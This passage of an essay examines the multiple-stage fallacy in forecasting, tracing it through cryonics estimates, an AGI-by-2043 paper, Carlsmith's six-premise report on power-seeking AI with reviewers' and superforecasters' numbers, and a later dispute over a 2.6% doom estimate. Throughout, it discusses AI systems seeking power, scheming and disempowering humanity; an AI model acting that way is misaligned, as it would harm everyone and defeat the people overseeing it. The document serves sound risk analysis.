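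Yudkowsky had arguably done this himself. He cited an estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The estimate's author, Jeff Kaufman (2016), replied within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He pointed to a footnote explaining that each probability assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed. He had also considered how earlier successes would affect later ones. He thought the cost of simulating a frozen person's brain was unlikely to be an obstacle, because computers would probably be very cheap if all the earlier steps had succeeded.

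Kaufman knew of no alternative route worth including. He put physical revival of the body below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are toxic. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He conceded that his first version contained so many categories for "other" failures that together they had a 75% chance of ruining the plan, and he later reduced them.

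Another commenter thought Kaufman might still not have conditioned his later estimates enough on the earlier steps succeeding. By his figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and most of the later dangers would then be smaller too. Adjusting about 30 probabilities for every such possibility is very difficult. Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine a surprise and fully take it into account, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But Yudkowsky never showed that Kaufman's numbers were wrong.

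There is also some evidence that breaking a question into stages helps. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters did it all the time. Kaufman gave the example of a conversion funnel, in which a business predicts how many website visitors will buy something by estimating how many continue at each step. He said these predictions are much better than guesses at the overall rate. But a business can measure how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next, so each figure is automatically conditional on reaching the step before, and nobody has such data for a future that will happen only once.

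Kaufman asked readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, because one election and one disputed estimate aren't enough to show how well it usually works. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly saw little evidence that people often make estimates that are too low, and worried more about overconfidence in badly thought-out models. Estimates that are too low can also be overconfident, because a forecaster who cautiously gives every stage too low a probability ends up extremely confident that the final outcome won't happen.

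### Why people overrate stories and underrate products

Yudkowsky's warning seems to conflict with research on the conjunction fallacy, in which people overestimate how likely combinations of events are. Tversky and Kahneman tested the problem about Linda, the bank teller, alongside one about Bill, an unimaginative man who might be an accountant, play jazz as a hobby, or both. Their subjects ranged from undergraduates with no training in statistics to doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses. Each subject ranked a list with both the combination and its separate parts for one character, and a list with only one or the other for the second character. In all 12 comparisons, subjects on average ranked the combination above its less likely part.

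People can make a similar mistake when no character is involved. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, much as a detailed story is easier to picture than a bare claim. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that the fallacy occurs in 80% or more of judgments about some events but is very rare for others.

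Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) tested the bias by having subjects choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the series by the probability of each event in it, and so overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, if 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, and you put each one back after drawing it, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is only 48%. If 10% are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws is 52%.

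The bias may have more than one mechanism. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) varied whether events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge the probability of combined events.

These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's because they concern a different task. The subjects judged a whole combination at once, while Silver judged each part and multiplied the results. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 72% chance given the earlier ones, so that its true probability is about 20%. Someone who hears the whole story may find it convincing and say 40%. If the same person considers each step separately and cautiously says 60% each time, the product is about 8%. Working step by step removes the influence of the vivid story, but multiplying compounds five small errors in the same direction.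 The reader can't assume that the truth lies between the two answers, let alone halfway.

The description of an event also changes how likely it seems. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judge a hypothesis more probable when its description lists the possibilities it contains, and less probable when the description lists the alternatives instead. For instance, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" would generally seem more likely than "death from an accident". A list of everything that could go wrong with a plan can therefore make success seem less likely without adding any information. This was another of Yudkowsky's complaints about Kaufman's work, and he maintained it after Kaufman revised the model.

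The same effect can inflate a probability. Suppose a pessimist lists ten independent routes to a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, because anything lower seems dismissive. The chance that at least one route leads there is then 40%. If the correct figure for each route is 1%, the total is under 10%. If the routes overlap, adding up their probabilities inflates the total further. People who argue this way often don't give any numbers. They call a danger "disjunctive" and leave the audience to feel that so many routes must make it likely, which makes the error harder to spot than when someone multiplies explicit percentages.

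### Less than 1% by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied the method to AI while trying to avoid these traps. They were entering an essay contest whose judges mostly put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that already works on a large scale for under $25 an hour, including in physical jobs, and called it "transformative AGI". They estimated the probability of each of ten stages, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and then did the same for 2100.

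| Stage | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots are widely available | 60% | 90% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 95% |
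| Nor does war | 70% | 90% |
| Nor do pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Nor does an economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All stages** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether their framework was a trick, and discussed Silver's mistake by name. They denied overlooking alternative routes or using unconditional probabilities. For example, they thought AGI would make both war and regulation more likely, so they lowered their estimates of the chances of avoiding them. They also offered their 41% estimate for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high number. It shows that ten stages needn't lead to a tiny probability, but it can't show that the figures for 2043 are right.

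They said much less about middling probabilities. One of their two principles for forecasting technology was to avoid extreme confidence without a very good argument, and they applied it to each stage. They found it hard to go as high as 80% for algorithms, or above 90% for avoiding a disruptive pandemic. This caution about each stage led them to near certainty about the result. By their own account, anyone using the framework will find it difficult to get above 10%. Even doubling every software and hardware probability, capped at 100%, and removing all delay from regulation and AI gives only about 14%.

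Their conditioning was also incomplete in at least one place. The 16% for running costs depends mainly on how much computation AGI needs compared with a human brain, and about 10 of those 16 percentage points come from futures in which AGI needs at most 1/100,000 as much. In such a future, AI could do a tenth of the world's work with roughly 300,000 silicon wafers of the improved chips they assumed, and they considered quantities like that about 90% achievable. Yet they gave the next stage, building enough chips and power plants, only 46%, because they averaged over seven levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers to more than a billion. Training might require far more chips than running the AI, which justifies some of their caution. But low running costs would still be a strong reason to expect AGI to need fewer chips.

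Progress since 2023 has made several of their assumptions outdated. They thought AI algorithms lacked something fundamental, and cited slow progress on self-driving cars, automated radiology and simulating a worm's nervous system. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The 60% for algorithms now looks too low. The 40% for fast learning looks like an even bigger underestimate, because it rested on the worry that AI might need decades of step-by-step practice to master skilled work, as people do. AI has not needed that for much of programming and mathematics. Physical skills remain a better reason to doubt fast learning, because they are harder to practise in simulation.

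Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of running costs has also aged badly, because the brain was a poor guide to the price of work on a computer. They calculated that human-level AI would have cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware, because they expected it to need something like the brain's computation, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model that used a trillion parameters per token and produced 100 tokens a second would need only 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would cost about 50 cents an hour at the chip prices and speeds in their paper. An agent may run many such processes at once, though, and low running costs don't enable it to do every job.

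The remaining stages are harder to check. Cheap robots still have to become reliable and numerous enough for most manual work, and nobody yet knows whether a war or strict regulation will intervene before 2043. But these stages aren't independent of the software stages. Faster progress in software raises the probability of almost every later stage, because it leaves more time to build factories and recover from setbacks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would be close to the deadline, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss it. They advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the risk of derailment substantially.

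Suppose, for illustration, that the first three stages now have a 90% chance each. If everything else stays the same, the total rises from 0.4% to about 8%. If the chance of building enough chips and power plants also rises to 85%, and each risk of derailment falls by half, the total reaches 24%, even if the robot stage stays at 60%. These inputs are guesses, but none of them is extreme, and together they multiply the original estimate by about 60.

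Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast could still come true, because their definition is demanding. AI that automated all office work but left most manual jobs to people would not meet it. They also concluded that the fundamental problems of alignment and existential risk would not become pressing within twenty years. Yet earlier in the paper they acknowledged that a superintelligent system might destroy humanity with a single exceptional act, such as releasing an engineered virus, and that its cost and ability to do ordinary jobs would then be irrelevant. They set such cases aside because they understood the contest to be about AI that does ordinary work on a large scale. Such a catastrophe could happen without cheap robots or enough chips to replace the world's workers, so their 0.4% is not an upper limit on its probability.

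## Carlsmith's six premises and the reviewers who disagreed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied probabilities to forecast when AI would arrive. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the same method to estimate the risk of catastrophe in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). He split the case for worry into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and reached about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy also collected reviews, and most reviewers let it publish their own probabilities for the same premises. The paper and its reviews are the fullest published test of multiplying the probabilities of premises about AI.

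Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers catastrophes from power-seeking AI in general, both unipolar (one system takes over) and multipolar (many do), and he doesn't divide it between them. He argues that if many systems share power, people could end up like chimpanzees today, who have no say in the world's future even though no single human rules it.

### The argument and its numbers

The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

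| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Narrower systems may do most of the work |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | Training may remove the problem, or testing may expose it |
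| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | People may still contain it |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a valuable future |

None of the premises is specifically about competition or regulation, but both affect several of Carlsmith's probability estimates. For premise 4, he expects the least responsible developers to use risky systems first, which puts pressure on everyone else to follow. For premise 5, he notes that frightening incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. People might also suffer a disaster that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, and still recover control.

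Carlsmith asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. As a partial check against the multiple-stage fallacy, he rewrote the argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). These multiply to 4.6%. He regarded his estimate as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

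In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if the first two premises were certain, his original probabilities for the other four would multiply to only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about at least one of those four.

The estimate for premise 2 has become outdated fastest. A critic later mocked the report for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Another researcher replied that the premise is narrower, because it requires strong incentives to build systems with all the APS properties, and the critic accepted the correction. But companies now openly compete to build AI agents, and the same researcher put the premise at 90% to 95%. The researcher's remaining doubt was that another design might be more useful by the time APS systems are feasible. If the first two premises have a 95% chance each and the rest keep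 their original numbers, the product of all six is 8.9%.

### One in 2ⁿ

Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that the method lowers the estimate. A forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain gives each stage about 50%, so the product of n stages is close to 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six stages give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The geometric mean of the two is 4.4%, close to Carlsmith's 5%. Soares worried that the report's estimate came mostly from its format.

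Carlsmith's numbers only partly fit this explanation. If caution had kept every premise near 50%, going from six premises to three should have raised his estimate eightfold. It stayed at about 5% because he gave the three broader premises lower probabilities, typically about 36% rather than 61%. But he deliberately made the two versions agree. If he settled on 5% with six premises and then chose three numbers to match, the shorter version repeats any mistake in the longer one.

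Soares tried both the three-premise and six-premise versions. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. As he had guessed, six premises gave a lower answer: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. Part of the drop came from splitting the last of the three premises, which he had put at 95%, into three claims. He gave those 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 90%. He considered even 77% too low, partly because he suspected that he still hadn't raised the later probabilities enough.

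His reasoning was that the future usually surprises forecasters, so if the first two items on a list of predictions come true, its author probably understood something, and the remaining items deserve much more trust. Carlsmith agreed, but the amount of extra trust depends on how surprising the early items were. If sceptics and pessimists both expected powerful AI by 2070, its arrival wouldn't be evidence for either group.

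### How much of the gap is about method

Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about the world. If Carlsmith kept his three-premise argument but took only one number from Soares, his estimate would rise from 4.6% to 6% with Soares's probability for APS systems by 2070, to 12% with Soares's view of alignment, or to 22% with Soares's view of what misaligned systems would do after deployment.

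That view of deployment depends on two beliefs about warnings. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale will probably never come. He also thinks people would fail to act on one if it did. He argued that Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet he didn't expect the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, and he doubted governments would do better against an industry that makes enormous profits.

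Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong public reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares accepted that such a disaster might change people's minds but thought it very unlikely. Carlsmith moved towards Soares's view on premise 5 and was considering a higher probability for it, because futures with a trillion dollars of damage may often be the same futures in which people lose control completely.

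### A conjunctive argument for survival

Carlsmith had also reversed his argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which came to 95%. In this version, humanity avoids catastrophe if any premise fails, for example because APS systems aren't feasible or nobody has strong incentives to build them. He meant it as a check on the tendency to give alarming claims low probabilities. Soares replied that this doesn't correct the multiple-stage fallacy, because catastrophe still requires all six premises to hold. A forecaster who said 50% at every step would put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 63 in 64.

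Soares offered an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers deal with alignment competently. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers, which weren't his own estimates, to show that equally modest guesses can produce a small risk or a large one, depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires several conditions to hold.

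Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether survival really requires all three conditions. People might survive a shorter timeline, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity is safe when all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance otherwise, its total chance of survival is 22.5% plus half of 77.5%, or about 61%. To get back to 95%, the chance of surviving without all three conditions would have to be about 94%.

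The two arguments can also describe different futures. Suppose a forecaster accepts both sets of numbers and thinks the three conditions are enough for survival but not necessary. Carlsmith's premises then all hold in about 5% of futures, which end in catastrophe, and Soares's conditions all hold in 22.5%, which end well. Neither argument covers the remaining 72.5%, so the forecaster has to judge those futures separately. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the catastrophe premises and treats the result as the total risk is assuming that all the remaining futures end well.

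Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, raised a similar problem about worlds with many developers. Lasting safety requires that nobody deploys an AI system that would disempower humanity, which is harder to achieve with more developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 90% chance of avoiding a disastrous deployment, the chance that all 20 avoided it would be only 12%. Readers tend to picture one particular system, and a forecaster who considers only a typical developer's system could give premise 4 much too low a probability. Carlsmith accepted that the report could have said more about the need to reach a lasting state of safety. He resisted Lifland's broader proposal to estimate the chance of reaching a good future, because it would raise questions such as how people might misuse well-aligned AI.

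### True conjunctiveness

Carlsmith thought that an argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good list of premises captures, so a long list is not always suspect. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events with almost nothing in common, and anyone who refused to multiply their probabilities would badly overestimate the chance. Similarly, stating an argument in only one or two premises can hide how much it requires.

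He thought the case for AI catastrophe had about three separate parts: powerful AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. Because reasonable people can doubt each part for different reasons, he rejected the charge that a three-premise version splits the argument into needless steps to make the risk look smaller.

Carlsmith recommended turning any factor that links the premises into a premise itself. For example, if Trump's success at every stage depended on his being an effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he was one, then allow for the chance that he could win even if he wasn't. For AI, Carlsmith suggested several possible links, including a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about most of the subject.

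This is better advice than just shortening the list, because a forecaster with fewer premises makes fewer overcautious guesses but may still misjudge how the remaining premises affect one another. A forecaster who names the link has to say how likely each premise is with and without it. People will still disagree about where an argument naturally divides. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought survival was the conjunctive side here.

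Carlsmith also doubted that his premises missed many routes to a takeover. Nearly every takeover story involves powerful AI, a hard alignment problem and the eventual disempowerment of humanity, and he didn't think other routes accounted for close to half of the risk. That seems right for misaligned AI that seeks power. He deliberately left out other dangers, such as people using obedient AI to seize power, so we can infer little from his 5% estimate about stories that don't need misalignment.

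### Ten people's numbers

Ten people, including Carlsmith, gave a probability for every premise. The group has philosophers such as David Thorstad and AI risk researchers such as Ben Garfinkel and Neel Nanda. The last column gives each person's overall estimate, which didn't have to equal the product of their probabilities for the premises.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate |
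|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
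| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |

The estimated probability that all six premises hold is about 5.6% if you average each premise across the ten people and then multiply the six averages, but about 10.6% if you multiply each person's own numbers first and then average the ten products.

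The second figure is higher because the same people tend to give high numbers throughout. For the same reason, multiplying the 2020 survey's average risk by its average share for one story could give too low a figure.

The right answer is 10.6% for someone who starts by trusting all ten people equally. Whenever a premise comes true, that person should put more trust in those who expected it and less in those who didn't. The right-hand column below includes this adjustment.

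| Premise | Plain average | Average if the earlier premises come true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 62% | 62% |
| 2. Incentives | 69% | 66% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 51% | 59% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 58% | 66% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 52% | 71% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 85% | 94% |
| **Product** | **5.6%** | **10.6%** |

Kokotajlo and Lifland together start with 20% of the weight and have 68% after five premises have come true. Changing the reviewers' weights doesn't always make the next premise more likely. Premise 2 becomes slightly less likely after premise 1 comes true, because the anonymous engineer and Thorstad both thought APS systems would probably be feasible but were less sure that people would have strong incentives to build them.

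Two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, account for much of the gap. Without them, the two methods give 3.0% and 4.0%. Leaving out Thorstad, an extreme sceptic, instead gives 7.5% and 11.8%, so his estimate doesn't explain the gap. There is also no special reason to trust these ten people equally. Reviewers of a report on AI catastrophe aren't a random sample of experts, and Carlsmith warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

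Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, although his six numbers multiply to only 44%. He said his real view was more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. It seems more likely that he considered his numbers for the later premises too low than that he was adding catastrophes that don't require all six premises. If he kept 77% for the first premise, the other five would have to be about 97% each, instead of about 89%, to reach 65%. The added catastrophes can hardly happen in the 23% of futures in which he expected no APS systems by 2070, so they would need about a 64% chance in the other futures where some premise fails.

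Garfinkel, a sceptic, was also surprised by his result. His numbers multiply to 0.4%, but he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He acknowledged that the long list of premises might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument is conjunctive.

### What the superforecasters said

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. By May 2023, their median estimates for the first three were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's. Their medians for the last three were 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower than his.

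Those six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median estimate for all six premises together was 1%. Multiplying the published medians would therefore understate the group's estimate by a factor of five. The difference doesn't prove that the superforecasters made a mistake, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians.

Asked more directly, the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI a 6% chance by 2200. Those answers imply a risk of at least 2.4%. Some of the increase over 1% presumably comes from the extra 130 years, so comparing the two estimates doesn't directly measure the effect of splitting the question.

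Carlsmith became somewhat more doubtful of his own view but didn't move far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments did little to persuade him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions. He also regarded premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, but even without it, their medians multiply to only 0.5%. The two sides disagree most about premises 4 and 5, whose combined probability is about 21 times higher on Carlsmith's numbers. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that alignment would be hard, but they expected people to prevent or contain the damage.

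### Correlated opinions and dependent events

One analyst checked whether the earlier reviewers' answers to different premises were correlated. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. If each pair were an independent coin toss, 13 or more positive results would occur only 0.4% of the time. But the same dozen or so people supplied the answers for every pair, so one consistent pessimist or sceptic could affect every pair. The analyst also had to fill in some numbers for Soares, who had answered only the three-premise version. The analyst told readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4%.

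This correlation between people's opinions helps explain the gap between 5.6% and 10.6%, but it doesn't show that one event makes another more likely.

The correlation between forecasters' estimates for two events doesn't show whether the events themselves are linked. Suppose ten forecasters all give a 50% chance of rain tomorrow in each of two neighbouring villages. Their estimates don't vary, so they show no correlation, but rain in one village makes rain in the other very likely. Now suppose half of a group gives an 80% chance to each of two events this year, a major earthquake in Chile and a volcanic eruption in Iceland, while the other half gives each a 20% chance. Their estimates are perfectly correlated, although neither event affects the other.

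An observer who doesn't know which half of the group to believe should still treat the earthquake as evidence that the eruption will happen. The observer initially gives each event a 50% chance. If the earthquake happens, the half that expected it deserves 80% of the observer's trust, and the probability of an eruption rises to 68%. The analyst argued similarly about AI that if your opponents correctly predict several stages you doubted, you should trust them more about the next one, even if you never understand their reasons.

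Carlsmith thought some of the links between his premises were probably of this kind. As far as he could see, the difficulty of alignment had little to do with when powerful AI would arrive or how well society would respond. His best explanation for why those premises might still be correlated was that someone like Yudkowsky might be right about all of them.

The distinction matters for reducing the risk. If intense competition causes both careless deployment and weak regulation, easing it would help with both. But if two premises are linked only because the same pessimists believe them, making one false would not affect the other.

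The reviewers' table isn't much help in finding links between events. Each number is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so a reviewer who thought hard alignment made disempowerment more likely should have included that in the number for premise 5. Working out how strong the reviewer thought the link was would also require their probability of disempowerment if alignment turned out to be easy, which the table doesn't give.

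Some reviewers suggested links between the events themselves, and not all of these increase the danger. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems would be closely tied to understanding their goals. If he is right, the arrival of APS systems would make premise 3 less likely. Wallace gave premise 3 a 30% chance and put the overall risk at 2%. The anonymous engineer also thought that making AI more capable might require better control over it, but still gave premise 3 an 80% chance.

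## A five-stage estimate of 2.6% and the reply to it

Carlsmith's reviewers gave conditional probabilities, as he had asked, but a few still distrusted the results of multiplying them. A later dispute was about whether careful conditioning is enough to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. It began when a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger agreed that the danger was serious but put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at only 2.6%.

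### Five ways out

The blogger listed five ways humanity might avoid this catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed. The right-hand column follows from his numbers.

| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if the earlier ones fail | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 63% |
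| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 18.9% |
| Near-disasters lead people to shut them down | 60% | 4.9% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% |
| None of these | | 2.6% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8. In about 82% of futures, people are safe because alignment succeeds, with or without extra research.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that people can also go wrong by failing to multiply, and that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He said his case differed from Silver's because Trump, once he had passed three stages, would very probably pass the rest, whereas a world with misaligned AI and no warnings might still survive.

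He used the chain rule, which holds however strongly the stages depend on each other. A critic therefore has to show that some of his probabilities would change if he really assumed the earlier failures had happened, or that catastrophe can happen in futures he counted as safe.

### Conditioning in name only

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, tried to show both in January 2026, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He granted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that the blogger had avoided the most obvious mistakes. But a forecaster can say "given that the earlier stages failed" and still use evidence that those failures have ruled out.

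Harms's best example concerns the two alignment stages. The second stage assumes that ordinary training has failed to make AI safe. Yet the blogger's reasons for expecting better methods to work included steering the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments, and Harms objected that these methods had already failed by assumption. The blogger also hoped to catch an AI scheming by reading its written reasoning. But catching the AI wouldn't fix it, and if the discovery frightened people into stopping, that would belong to a different stage.

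Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is easy in 75% of futures, where any given approach works 90% of the time, and hard in the other 25%, where any given approach works 10% of the time. Before either is tried, ordinary training and better methods each have a 70% chance of working. But if ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 75%, and the chance that better methods work drops to 30%. Replacing the blogger's second 70% with 30%, and changing nothing else, raises his estimate from 2.6% to 6%.

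The two identical figures don't prove that he forgot to update, because he might have started with more than 70% confidence in better methods and then lowered it. The reasons he gave are stronger evidence against him than the numbers.

A commenter complained that Harms had read the blogger too literally. Harms had attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, but the blogger probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that he should have checked. The broader reading makes the 70% for ordinary training easier to defend, since the estimate then covers the best methods companies already use. But it makes the double counting worse, because more methods must have failed before the next stage begins.

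Harms also suggested merging the two stages. The blogger's numbers imply a 91% chance that alignment succeeds one way or the other, and many people who would accept 70% for each stage might hesitate to say 91%.

The shutdown stage raises a similar problem. Harms thought it required an AI strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch and stop. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 33%, well below the blogger's 60%. Using 33% raises the blogger's total from 2.6% to 4.4%. Here Harms uses the method he criticises, and his 80% figures have the same weakness, because people who had just united against a dangerous AI and beaten it would be unusually willing to ban it.

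Harms's point about competition is stronger. If safety methods make AI less capable or more expensive, companies in a race may never adopt them. He also expects that governments alarmed by a disaster would shut down civilian research and race one another with their own projects. Rivalry can therefore prevent both the adoption of better alignment methods and a lasting ban. A forecaster who reaches the shutdown stage should suspect that competition is fiercer than average and lower the estimated chance of a shutdown.

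### A 99% chance every year

The blogger also defended his estimate by taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, rather than by its details. Harms replied that this reintroduces the fallacy, because each later stage describes a specific and strange world, and a forecaster who relies on general uncertainty isn't using what the earlier stages reveal about that world.

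He illustrated this by dividing survival into stages instead. To survive a century of superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of surviving that year. But a 99% chance for each of a hundred years gives about a 37% chance of surviving them all, and so a 63% chance of doom.

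Each 99% in this example is supposed to be conditional on surviving the earlier years. By 2093, people would have lived with superintelligence for more than sixty years, which would be good evidence that they had made it safe, so the later years should be much safer than the early ones. It is also impossible to judge such numbers by feel, because raising each year's chance of survival from 99% to 99.9% lowers the risk over the century from 63% to about 10%.

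Harms would keep only two stages. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might still go well. If the blogger's shutdowns count as part of the first stage, his numbers give about a 15% chance that people don't build it or stop in time. In the remaining futures, the chance of catastrophe is 3%. Harms considers anyone who puts that conditional risk below 5% overconfident or uninformed. With the stages regrouped, the blogger has to defend one bold claim, that superintelligence would be about 97% safe, instead of several moderate ones, though this doesn't settle who is right.

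### The catastrophes outside the product

Harms's objection that matters most for multipolar stories is that the five stages don't properly cover gradual disempowerment, people being outcompeted by AI, or people giving up their humanity to keep pace. He recommended *What failure looks like* as an introduction to such dangers. Better conditioning can't correct this omission, because the missing catastrophes may happen in futures that the blogger counted as safe.

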